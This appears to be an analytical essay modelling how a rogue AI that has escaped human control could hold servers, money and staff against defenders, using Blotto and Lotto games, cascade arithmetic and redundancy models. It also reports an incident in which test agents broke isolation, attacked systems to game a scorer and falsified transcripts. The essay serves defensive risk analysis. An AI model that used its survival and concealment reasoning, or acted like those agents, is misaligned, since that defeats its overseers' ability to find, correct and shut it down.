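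The Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel first described in 1921, is a standard model in the economics of conflict for studying two sides that both adapt. Each side has a fixed budget and divides it among several targets without seeing the other side's division. Whoever puts more on a target wins it. Each side has to randomise, because an opponent who could predict its division would beat it.

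*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a survey of these games, relies mainly on a simpler version called the General Lotto game. In it, a side has to keep to its budget only on average, so it can overspend on one occasion if it underspends on others. That would be unrealistic for a single battle, but it makes the mathematics much easier.

In these models, the side that holds the targets is usually called the defender. Here the defenders are the people opposing the AI, so it's clearer to call the two sides the holder and the raider. The holder has a budget of X, the raider has a budget of Y, and there are n targets.

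If each side only wants to win as much value as possible, the number of targets makes no difference. With equal budgets, the holder keeps half the total value on average, whether there is one target or a hundred.

The result changes in a weakest-link contest, where the holder wins only if it at least matches the raider at every target. Its chance of winning is then:

- X/(2nY), if X is less than nY
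- 1 − nY/(2X), if X is at least nY

The holder needs n times the raider's budget (X = nY) to have even odds. It is in the same position as someone defending one target against an opponent n times as rich.

This follows from each side's best strategy. The raider picks one target at random and puts its whole attack there, because a second success would add nothing. The holder doesn't know which target the raider will pick, so it chooses a random amount of protection and puts that same amount on every target. With n targets, matching an attack of a given size therefore takes the holder n times the resources the raider uses.

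If the holder's budget is too small to compete every time, it sometimes leaves everything unprotected and saves its budget for other occasions. It competes with probability X/(nY). When it does, both sides choose an amount from the same range, so it wins half the time, and its overall probability of winning is X/(2nY). If the holder's budget is large enough to compete every time, the raider sometimes doesn't attack.

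Now put the AI in the holder's place. The table gives its chance of keeping everything with one indispensable holding and with four.

| AI's budget compared with the defenders' | One holding | Four holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 12.5% |
| Twice as large | 75% | 25% |
| Four times as large | 87.5% | 50% |
| Twenty times as large | 97.5% | 90% |

A budget here means how much each side can bring to bear on a target, which dollars may measure poorly. For example, a court order costs very little, but an AI might have to spend a great deal to resist one.

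The same theorem applies to an AI whose only goal is to survive, with the two sides' roles swapped. If the AI can survive by keeping any one of the four holdings, the defenders have to win all four. With equal budgets, the AI then survives with probability 87.5%.

An AI under attack would have to choose between protecting its power and protecting its survival, because the same budget can't do both. To keep all four holdings, it has to spread its protection evenly, whereas to make sure of keeping one, it should protect only that one and abandon the rest.

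### Contests in which effort costs money

In Clark and Konrad's original model, neither side has a fixed budget. Each chooses how much effort to make, and that effort is subtracted from whatever it wins. A side's chance of winning at a front equals its share of the total effort there, so a side that makes three-quarters of the effort has a three-quarters chance of winning.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, presented this model's solution and proved that its equilibrium is unique. If the holder values its n targets at less than n − 1 times what the raider would gain by breaking through, the holder's payoff falls to zero and it sometimes gives up.

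An AI with four indispensable holdings would therefore have to value them at more than three times what defenders would gain by taking one. If the two values were equal, the AI would give up two times out of three. When it did fight, it would have a 75% chance of keeping each holding and a 32% chance of keeping all four. Overall, it would keep all four between 10% and 11% of the time, which is close to the Lotto result for equal budgets. With only one holding, it would always fight and would win half the time.

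The AI could give up by switching from the plan that needed all four holdings to one that needed fewer, without shutting itself down.

The two models imply different strategies for a raider. In Clark and Konrad's contest, the raider does best to attack every target a little, because the first bit of effort at each one improves its chances most. In the other model, where the larger effort always wins, the raider should attack at most one target.

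Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions with four targets on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University, who played for money. Keeping all four targets was worth 200 tokens to the holder. Taking at least one was worth 40 tokens to the raider in some rounds and 80 in others.

| Rule for winning a target | Raider's prize | Rounds the raider won | Rounds in which it attacked at most one target |
|---|---|---|---|
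| Chance, in proportion to effort | 40 | 51% | 54% |
| Chance, in proportion to effort | 80 | 68% | 51% |
| Larger effort always wins | 40 | 33% | 89% |
| Larger effort always wins | 80 | 68% | 81% |

Even when the holder's prize was five times the raider's, the raider won between a third and a half of the rounds. The holders mostly behaved as the theory predicts, covering all four targets or sometimes none.

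The raiders tended to concentrate on one target even when in theory they should have spread out. This may have reduced their earnings. After excluding the most extravagant bids, Kovenock and colleagues calculated that raiders with the smaller prize would earn 6.7 tokens on average by attacking all four targets and 3.8 by attacking one. With every bid included, however, the averages were close, at 3.1 and 2.8.

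Students dividing tokens among four boxes are in a very different situation from governments pursuing an AI, but the students found the raider's simplest strategy without being taught it, and it worked fairly well.

### How a hidden AI departs from the model

In all these games, both sides know where every target is. Defenders looking for a hidden AI wouldn't know this, so they couldn't attack any target they hadn't found.

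The defenders may need to find fewer of the AI's holdings than one would expect, however, because in the Lotto game the raider, which is their role here, attacks only one target anyway. Suppose an AI needs four holdings and has the same budget as the defenders, who have found one of them. If the AI doesn't know which one they have found, and each is equally likely, it has to protect all four. Its chance of keeping everything is then 12.5%, the same as if the defenders had found all four. If it does know, it can move all its protection to that holding, and its chance rises to 50%.

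Hiding helps the AI mainly because it means the defenders may have found nothing. If we assume a 30% chance that they have found a holding, and the AI can't tell whether they have or which one, the AI keeps everything about 74% of the time.

The weakest-link result also assumes that the targets are equally exposed, but an AI's holdings probably wouldn't be. For example, an employee who has to talk to outsiders is more exposed than a copy of the AI's weights that sits unused on a disk.

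*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) models a holder that faces several kinds of attack, any of which could defeat it. The raider has a separate budget for each kind. Each budget is divided by the holder's protection against that kind of attack, and the results are added to give a total, α. The holder wins with probability 1 − α/2 if α is 1 or less, and with probability 1/(2α) if α is more than 1.

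Suppose an AI faces four kinds of attack. Its protection is ten times the raider's resources for three of them, but only equal to the raider's resources for the fourth. The ratios of the raider's resources to the AI's protection add up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1, or 1.3, and the AI wins 38% of the time. Making itself perfectly safe against the first three attacks would raise this only to 50%. Protecting itself as well against the fourth as it already does against the others would raise it to 80%. One badly exposed holding may therefore matter more than several well-protected ones.

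Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn were mainly interested in protection that works against more than one kind of attack. In one example, the raider has 3 units for a heavy attack and 1 unit for a light one. The holder has some protection that works only against the heavy attack, and some flexible protection that works against either, though only 80% as well against the heavy one.

An AI with 1 unit of the specialised protection and 4 units of the flexible kind would win 15% of the time if it could use the flexible units only against the light attack. If it can divide them freely, it should put about 55% of them against the heavy attack, which raises its chance to 30%. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn proved that their formula is exact for two kinds of attack in this arrangement. For five kinds, their computer calculations gave practically identical upper and lower limits on the holder's chances.

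The AI still has to divide its flexible protection, since a unit it uses against one attack isn't available against the other. It can shift units to correct an imbalance, but each extra kind of attack adds to the total protection it needs.

A defense that covered every holding at once would help the AI much more. Four holdings that share one defense are effectively one target, so an AI with the same budget as the defenders would keep them half the time instead of one time in eight. Bier and Gutfraind note that broad protection, such as border security, can work better than strengthening individual assets. The nearest equivalent for an AI might be a government that sheltered it, or the fear of retaliation that protected Frederick the Great's wagons. The AI would then depend heavily on the government's goodwill or on the threat remaining credible.

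The assumption that the AI needs every holding will often be wrong. It is also the easiest assumption for an analyst to check, by asking what would stop if each holding disappeared. Paarporn and Marden describe a network in which the holder must protect every point along at least one route, while the raider must block every route. An AI with two complete sets of servers, money and staff would be in a similar position. Defenders could stop it by taking the servers from one set and the money from the other, provided the AI couldn't combine what was left.

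No similarly simple formula exists for an AI that needs six sites out of ten. Paarporn and Marden report that even for contests in which the holder needs a majority of the targets, researchers have worked out the best strategies exactly only when there are three targets. An analyst can still use the k-out-of-n calculation as a rough guide, but it will probably overstate the AI's safety if the defenders know which sites are easier to take.

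## Estimate how holdings are found and how one find leads to others

A holding that the AI can't do without is a weak point only if somebody can find it. An analyst therefore needs to estimate how likely defenders are to find each holding and how many others each find would lead them to.

### Traces that outsiders can see

Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that an AI outside human control might leave. They rate each for feasibility (how reliably an analyst could spot it with current methods) and value (how much an analyst would learn from it). The ratings are working judgements rather than measurements.

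| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations published by users in which an AI schemes or ignores instructions | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run frontier models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide how much the AI is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or new copies of the AI | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
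| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in public databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
| Security weaknesses at companies that sell AI agents | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring habits in how agents set up servers and websites | Medium | Medium |
| Odd routes to a decision | Medium | Medium |
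| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

The two traces that rate high on both counts concern behaviour. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed more than 183,000 chatbot conversations that users had made public, and found 698 credible incidents of scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Such a conversation can show that an AI deceived someone, but not where the AI keeps its servers or money. New copies of an AI would be a much better clue to its holdings, but outsiders would struggle to see them without data that only a regulator could obtain.

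Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to model providers the most reliable signal, because an agent that relies on a commercial model can't avoid producing it. The cybersecurity director they interviewed called watching this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But they rate its feasibility as only medium, because ordinary software sends so much of the same kind of traffic that volume alone is weak evidence of an agent.

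Even an accurate test can flag mostly innocent accounts when rogue ones are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, one of which is controlled by a rogue AI, and a test flags 99% of rogue accounts and 0.1% of innocent ones. The test will flag about 1,000 innocent accounts, so each flagged account has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of belonging to the AI. If the provider then applies a second test to the flagged accounts, equally accurate and independent of the first, about one innocent account will remain flagged, and the chance rises to roughly a half. Combining weak clues therefore helps defenders a lot, provided the clues are independent.

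Real tests may perform much worse than this. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that after years of trying to flag odd behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written signatures for known threats worked better. But when Bollinger and colleagues published their paper in June 2026, defenders had no confirmed rogue AI to base a signature on.

An AI also leaves fewer traces as it moves to its own machines. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that an agent running an open model entirely on hardware its operator controls leaves almost no traces visible from outside. Some of their interviewees weren't very worried about this yet. One, a software engineer, said that models on computers costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart", and expected rising hardware prices to push advanced AI further towards the big cloud companies.

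That reassurance applies to cheap computers. An AI that ran its own weights on one or two servers built for AI would not need a model provider either, though its suppliers, landlord and employees could still expose it. Bollinger and colleagues note that when an agent runs locally, a report from someone who has dealt with it may be the only outside record that anything happened. No government or company has committed to investigating such reports.

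### How hard the search could be

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) considers how authorities would find the hardware running a rogue AI in an emergency. In its optimistic scenario, the AI has spread to only a few data centres, which the authorities easily locate and shut off. In its pessimistic scenario, many copies run on consumer computers or on a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), and finding them all could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

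Barnett and colleagues don't estimate how likely either scenario is. Their range is compatible with the ratings above because the two papers mostly cover different machines. An agent that depends on a commercial model has to deal with a company that keeps records, while a copy on a hijacked home computer may not have to deal with any such company.

An AI hard enough to find in this way would probably survive. It could also operate at scale only if it got enough useful work out of those computers. If the interviewees are right about cheap hardware, it would have to choose between machines that are hard to find and machines that are good enough for a large plan. Better small models would ease that trade-off.

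Specialised AI chips are moderately easy to find because somebody has to make and deliver them. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, or to inspecting data centres periodically. They consider chips that can securely verify their own location much less ready. They want international tracking to begin soon because it will become harder the longer governments wait. They also suggest stronger identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms. These checks are meant to stop a rogue AI from spreading, but they would also give investigators a record of who opened each account.

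Each holding needs a separate estimate for each defender. In the invented robot company, the bank knows about the account, the landlord knows about the workshop, and the grid operator knows how much electricity the company uses, but none of them knows that they are dealing with an AI. If an investigator discovered this, the company's lease and bank records could lead to nearly everything else in the inventory within days.

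### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade is a series of discoveries in which each holding found leads to others. For example, the police might arrest a technician, find the workshop's address on his phone, and find letters from the AI's bank there. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to work out whether one infection will cause an outbreak as we can use to estimate whether one find will cause a cascade.

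Call two sites linked if something at one could lead investigators to the other, such as a message or a shared account. Let t be the probability that finding one site exposes any particular site linked to it. The expected number of further finds from each find is then:

R = t × links

If R is less than 1, each round of discoveries is smaller on average than the one before, and the cascade dies out. The expected total, including the original find, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). If R is more than 1, the cascade can grow until defenders run out of sites to find.

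The table assumes that t is 1%.

| Arrangement | Links per site | R | What follows from one find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sites, all linked to one another | 49 | 0.49 | About two finds in all |
| 200 sites, all linked to one another | 199 | 1.99 | Possible collapse |
| Separate cells of six sites | 5 | 0.05 | Barely more than one find in all |

The AI with 200 sites is in a far worse position than the AI with 50, but its collapse isn't certain. There is a 14% chance (0.99¹⁹⁹) that the original find exposes nothing else, and some cascades stop after two or three finds. The probability q that a cascade dies out early satisfies q = e^(−R(1 − q)), which gives about 21% here. The other 79% of the time, defenders would eventually find about 160 of the 200 sites.

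The tipping point is R = 1. An AI reaches it with 101 fully linked sites if t is 1%, but with only 21 if better records or more persistent detectives raise t to 5%. Nobody has measured t for a rogue AI, so these figures show how the risk changes with t and the number of sites, rather than how large it is.

A larger AI also gives defenders more places to start. Suppose they have a 1% chance each month of finding any given site without a lead from another. If the AI had ten fully linked sites, they would find about 0.11 sites a month, counting the cascades. If it had 50, they would find about 0.98, nearly nine times as many from five times as many sites. This version of the exposure argument doesn't require every site to be indispensable.

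With separate cells, R doesn't have to depend on size, because an AI can add cells without linking them to the existing ones. But sites in different cells can't easily help one another.

### Where the approximation fails

The calculation treats a cascade as a branching process, in which each find leads to new finds at the same rate no matter how many sites have already been found. In a real network, two finds may lead to the same site, and the number of sites left to find keeps falling. With 50 sites, this lowers the expected total only slightly, to just below two. The difference becomes large once R exceeds 1, because the number of finds in a branching process can then grow forever.

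Links also don't fail independently. Suppose each of the 50 sites has a 1% chance of containing a complete list of the others. Finding one site still leads to 0.49 further finds on average, but there is now a 99% chance that it reveals no other sites and a 1% chance that it reveals all of them. An AI that could survive losing two or three sites would be safe from most of the cascades in the original calculation, but not from the discovery of a complete list. An analyst should therefore estimate the average and also ask what a single computer or employee could reveal.

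The average number of links can mislead too. Suppose 50 sites form a star, in which one central site is linked to each of the other 49 and there are no other links. The average site has only about two links. If t is 20%, that average gives R = 0.39 and a total of about 1.6 finds. But anyone who reaches the centre will find nearly ten more sites on average, so the true expected total is about 3.3.

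Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, Defence, and Contagion in Networks*, model a designer who builds a network and decides where to put its defences. An adversary then attacks, and a successful attack can spread along the links. The designer can't just remove the links, because a connected network is worth more than the same nodes separately. Under a wide range of conditions, the designer does best by building a star and putting all the defences at its centre. An attacker who captures an outer node then has to beat those defences to get any further. Under other conditions, several centres or several separate networks work better.

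This result is a reason to doubt that more links always mean more danger, since the obstacles along those links also matter. But it assumes an adversary that spreads by winning fights, whereas an investigator spreads by learning things. The invented robot company is roughly a star with the director at its centre, and the AI can't shield her from investigators. If she tells the police where the workshop is, they will still know the address however well the workshop is protected.

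R also leaves out time. Investigators may need months to get a warrant, or may leave a site alone for a while to see who visits it. A cascade that would eventually reach 160 sites may be too slow to stop a plan that needs only a few more weeks.

### Starting a rogue deployment and sustaining one

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, studied whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could hide from those companies. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

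METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth and at predicting what an opponent would do.

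A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of an AI, and managed to disable or fool the company's existing monitors with modest effort. If those monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR thinks this matters because the most advanced models still did their hard thinking in ordinary language that a company could read. The exercise is the clearest evidence so far that an AI may find it easier to begin operating than to keep going, though this depends on somebody investigating.

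METR acknowledged limits to its assessment. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could redact information about themselves. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. The companies owned the computers the agents ran on, so they had records and powers that outside defenders would lack. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

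### The Hugging Face incident

Four months after METR's assessment period, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they communicated without authorisation, reached the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

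OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They aimed to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it.

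Everything the agents held belonged to someone else. They ran on computing OpenAI provided, and their message board was inside one of its systems. They had Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed on the internet, and access to a cloud machine rented by someone who had been hacked. Later they could run code on Hugging Face's servers and had administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. METR does not describe them having employees, buildings or money in reserve. The owners could take all of this back once they understood what was happening.

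OpenAI took a while to discover what its agents had done. METR recounts that OpenAI has acknowledged that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. It learned that its agents were responsible for the attack only after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. Each company had noticed something, but they had to share what they knew to see the whole incident.

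OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. That may be true, but assessing how well safeguards work was outside METR's remit.

The attack ended for several reasons. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including every central coordinator that METR identified. METR doesn't know why. The remaining agents had also found little that helped them trick the scorer, and activity fell sharply. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off their access. But agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems afterward, so losing one holding did not make them lose the others.

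Anyone with a copy of the message board could easily trace the agents that had posted there, so t in the cascade calculation was close to 1 for those agents. METR received about 1.2 million entries from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, which together covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. Reading these records was harder. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts. The falsification they saw was all small in scale, but they could not rule out larger cases that were harder to spot.

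A more capable AI might behave very differently. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test, and METR found no sign that they tampered with transcripts to deceive humans. An AI that wanted to stay hidden for years would have less reason to post its plans on a message board with 1,200 participants. It might also be better at the stealth that METR found lacking in the spring. But defenders would also have better tools, and an AI with money and employees would leave traces that these agents had no chance to leave. An analyst can't use the two cases to set a value of t for an AI that has escaped and has its own servers, because they only show what particular agents did on their owners' computers in 2026.

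### Holdings that nobody has found

An AI may have holdings that nobody has found yet. An outsider who looked at OpenAI's public record in June 2026 would have seen no attack on Hugging Face and might have concluded that OpenAI's agents were behaving. According to OpenAI's account, the agents had by then been using secret message boards for weeks.

A search that finds nothing is evidence that there is nothing to find, but its strength depends on what the search could have found. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that an AI has a second data centre. Investigators run a search that would find it 60% of the time if it existed, and they find nothing. The chance that it exists falls to 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29%. Another independent search of the same quality would reduce it to about 14%. But if the investigators checked only rented cloud servers, and any second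 data centre would belong to the AI, they could not have found it, so the chance stays at 50%.

When defenders have found some holdings, they can estimate how many remain by comparing separate searches. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose investigators who follow bank records find 12 of an AI's sites, and a team that studies network traffic finds 10. Six sites are on both lists, so the bank investigators found 60% of the network team's sites. If they also found 60% of all the sites, there are about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, which leaves about four still to find.

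That estimate is probably too low, because some sites are easier to find than others. Both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so their lists will overlap more than they would by chance. A site that uses neither banks nor the internet would not be on either list, however many times the teams searched.

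## Test what redundancy and dispersal buy, and what they cost

An AI that expects to lose assets can keep spares. Spares work very well under the right conditions, so an analyst should establish how effective they can be before looking for their flaws.

### What a few spares would do

The earlier calculation gave the AI four indispensable holdings, each with an assumed 5% risk of loss every month. In this version, the AI keeps extra copies of each holding and, at the end of each month, replaces any it has lost. A copy could be a second server, bank account or technician.

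With one copy of each holding, the AI has an 8.5% chance of getting through the year without a fatal loss. With two, defenders have to take both copies of the same holding within one month. The chance of that in any month is 0.05², or 0.25%, for each kind of holding, so the AI's chance of getting through the year rises to 89% (0.9975⁴⁸). With three copies, it rises to 99%.

These numbers weaken the exposure argument. With eight extra holdings, a plan that would almost certainly have failed would almost certainly succeed. Even if defenders doubled their rate of finds to 10% a month, the AI with three copies of everything would still get through the year 95% of the time.

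Much of the benefit of redundancy here depends on prompt replacement. If the AI could replace nothing until the end of the year, two copies of each holding would give it only a 39% chance, and three copies 66%.

The calculation also assumes the losses are independent. An AI with three copies of each holding has twelve holdings, and at 5% a month it loses about seven of them in a year. The 99% figure is right only if investigators learn nothing about the other holdings from those seven losses, and if no single event ever causes the loss of two holdings.

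### One event that takes everything

A common-cause failure is a single event that removes several supposedly independent holdings at once. Suppose the AI faces a 1% chance each month of an event that exposes everything it has. Its chance of avoiding one for a year is 0.99¹², or 89%, and adding copies can't raise the yearly figure above that. With this risk included, two copies of each holding give 79% and three give 88%, so a fourth would add almost nothing. Over three years, the maximum falls to 70%.

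Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish these events from cascades in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. A common cause doesn't need links between holdings, since two cells that have never exchanged a message can both fail because they rent from the same company. An AI that cuts the links between its cells protects itself against cascades but may still lose every cell at once.

Engineers divide a shared cause of failure into two parts. The root cause is what goes wrong, such as a cloud company closing an AI's accounts. The coupling factor is what exposes several holdings to it, such as keeping every account with that company. Engineers can work on either part, but an AI has little control over a cloud company's decisions, so it would mostly have to reduce the coupling.

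The most widely used way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits the rate at which a part fails, λ, into two:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first term covers failures that affect only one copy, and the second covers failures that affect every copy at once. β is therefore the fraction of a part's failures that have a shared cause. In the example above, each copy has a 5% risk of its own and a 1% shared risk, so β is about one-sixth.

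The next table keeps each copy's total risk at 5% a month and varies β. Each kind of holding has its own shared cause of loss, so an event that took all the AI's bank accounts would not affect its servers.

| β | Two copies of each | Three copies of each | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 87% | 97% | 98% |
| 10% | 71% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 46% | 48% | 48% |

If 30% of losses have a shared cause, the AI does about as well with two copies as with a hundred.

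Nobody has measured β for an AI's holdings. For industrial safety equipment, the checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives 1% to 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves, and an older checklist by Humphreys gives 30% when every factor is at its worst. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in the IEC checklist look arbitrary. Both checklists describe equipment that nobody is attacking. An AI's β could easily be higher, because defenders would look for shared causes of failure.

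The model understates the AI's chances in one respect, because it assumes that a shared event always takes every copy. A police operation in one country may miss the copies in another. Suppose the 1% monthly event takes each holding with probability one half. Three copies of each holding then give the AI a 94% chance of getting through the year, and five give it 98%. This is the best argument for dispersal as opposed to simple redundancy, since spreading holdings over owners and jurisdictions can limit the loss from such an event to about half of them.

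To estimate β, an analyst has to look for what the holdings have in common. Four things are likely candidates:

- **The same model and habits.** Every copy may make the same mistake, and defenders who learn to recognise one copy may recognise the rest.
- **The same source of money.** Cells that live off one reserve all stop paying their bills if somebody freezes or steals it.
- **The same supplier.** Besides cloud companies, this includes chipmakers. Barnett and colleagues note that a few dozen advanced factories make the chips on which AI progress relies. Closing them wouldn't take away a chip the AI already had, but the AI couldn't avoid the shortage by moving to another country.
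- **The same coordinating channel.** The simultaneous stop of many agents during the Hugging Face attack looks like this kind of failure, although METR doesn't know the cause.

Extra copies can also make a shared loss more likely, because investigators can find and learn from each one. Suppose each loss has a 2% chance of revealing something that exposes all the others. The AI's chance of getting through the year is then 81% with two copies of each holding, 86% with three, 82% with four, and 62% with ten, so with these invented numbers it should stop at three.

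### Copies of one AI and cells of people

A human organisation has some diversity without planning for it. Two cells of smugglers have leaders with different temperaments, so a trick that fools one may not fool the other. Copies of one AI have the same weights, so if they receive the same information, they will tend to make the same decisions, including the same mistakes.

If ten copies of an AI encounter a trap that catches any given copy 20% of the time, it will catch two on average, whether they decide independently or all think exactly alike. The chance that it catches all ten is about one in ten million if they decide independently and 20% if they think alike. But the chance that it catches none is also higher for identical copies, at 80% compared with 11% for independent ones. An AI that needs all ten copies is therefore better off if they are identical, while one that needs only a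 single survivor is better off if they decide independently.

Real copies would fall somewhere between these extremes. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents joined the attack and others didn't, although they all ran on just a few models. The agents had different tasks, so we can't infer from this how differently they would have behaved in the same situation.

Engineers have a similar worry about ordinary software. Unlike identical pumps, which wear out at different times, two copies of a program with the same bug will both fail on the input that triggers it. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta-factor model to digital control systems to account for features peculiar to software.

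An AI could create some kinds of diversity more easily than a gang could, because it can give its copies different jobs and instructions in seconds, while the gang has to find different people. But a single model would choose all the differences, and defenders might learn how it chooses. Changing the copies' weights would make them differ more fundamentally, but the AI would then have to rely on systems that might have different goals. Rausand and Lundteigen mention that some industries avoid diversity in their safety equipment because the added complexity can cause maintenance mistakes.

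Capture is also worse for an AI than for a human group. Defenders with a working copy of an AI could duplicate it many times and see how each duplicate reacts to a different offer, which police can't do with a prisoner. The results would apply to the copies still at large. So an analyst should probably begin with a higher β for copies of one AI than for human cells, and lower it if the copies behave differently under pressure.

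### Thinking and training over slow links

Dispersal slows the AI only slightly if each site can hold a whole copy of it. A site with the one or two AI servers that a frontier model needs can run its copy at full speed, however far away the other sites are. If no site is big enough, the AI has to split a single copy among machines in different places, which must pass intermediate results to one another for every token.

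In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) split a 30-billion-parameter model among three graphics cards. Moving data between the cards took 17.8% of the running time when all three were in one data centre, and 56.6% when they were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

Better software recovers much of that loss. In separate tests, Chen and colleagues' system, BloomBee, produced 104 tokens a second over links of 45 gigabits per second and 67 over links of 20 megabits per second, more than 2,000 times slower. These totals were split among 32 simultaneous requests, so each received only two or three tokens a second. Chen and colleagues had in mind work that can wait, such as processing a large set of documents. An AI could draft plans at that speed, but it would struggle to respond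 to an intruder on its network.

Training is harder to disperse, because in the usual method all the machines must have the same weights after every step. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested training over links of 100 and 200 megabits per second, with one graphics card at each site. Fully synchronised training used about 1% of the available computing power. When each machine mixed its weights only with its neighbours, training used 49% on the slower links and 66% on the faster ones. But the model was worse, and the copies' weights drifted much further apart.

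The delay can also be long enough to matter to a three-year plan. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes training a small model, with 800 million parameters, on very long texts. An ordinary method ran more than 20 times slower over home-style links of 300 megabits per second than over a data-centre network, and would have needed over 150 days to finish. A version that compressed the data before sending it matched the quality of the model trained in one place.

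A team at Google has gone furthest in making training survive the loss of chips. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided the chips into eight groups that trained separately and sent updates to a central synchroniser, which didn't wait for groups that had fallen behind. For models of up to 9 billion parameters, this method matched the results of ordinary training while using about a hundredth of the network capacity. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, the eight groups did useful work 88% of the time, against 58% for a conventional system that could also carry on with fewer chips.

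These simulated failures were random and temporary, whereas a server seized by police wouldn't come back. The central synchroniser would also be an obvious target for defenders, although it is small and runs on ordinary processors. *SPICE* (2026) does without one by having each machine exchange small parts of its weights directly with many others, which limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows. In *Go With The Flow*, Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025) trained models on machines that could join or leave at any time, spread across ten locations, and took up to 45% less time than earlier methods.

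*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) briefly reviews work on dispersed training, argues that the field "may be more advanced than many researchers are aware", and mentions a public training run of a 7.5-billion-parameter model. An analyst shouldn't assume that dispersed training is impossible. But these models are small, and none of this work shows that anyone could train a frontier model on scattered machines. An AI in hiding could keep running its existing weights much more easily than it could train a successor.

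### Cells that cannot share

An AI can protect itself against some shared causes of failure by sealing its cells off from one another, but the cells can then no longer pool what they have. If each of ten cells has a tenth of the money, none of them can buy anything that costs a fifth of it.

Sealing also wastes spares because cells can't share them. If an AI has two complete sets of the four holdings and can combine them, it fails only when it loses both copies of the same holding. If each set belongs to a sealed cell, one lost server stops the first cell and one frozen account stops the second, even though the two cells still have a working server and a working account between them. The table gives the chance that the AI has at least one complete set throughout the year. It assumes, generously, that a surviving cell rebuilds a lost one at the end of each month.

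| Arrangement | Two sets | Three sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no shared event | 89% | 99% |
| Pooled, with a 1% monthly event that takes everything | 79% | 88% |
| Sealed cells, no shared event | 66% | 93% |
| Sealed cells, with the same 1% event | 58% | 82% |

With two sets, the AI does better by pooling its holdings and accepting the shared risk. With three, sealing the cells raises its chance from 88% to 93%, but only if this removes the shared risk completely. If the cells are still copies of one model that defenders can recognise, the AI does worse by sealing them than by pooling. And a cell that can rebuild another must know something about it, so the cells can't be completely sealed.

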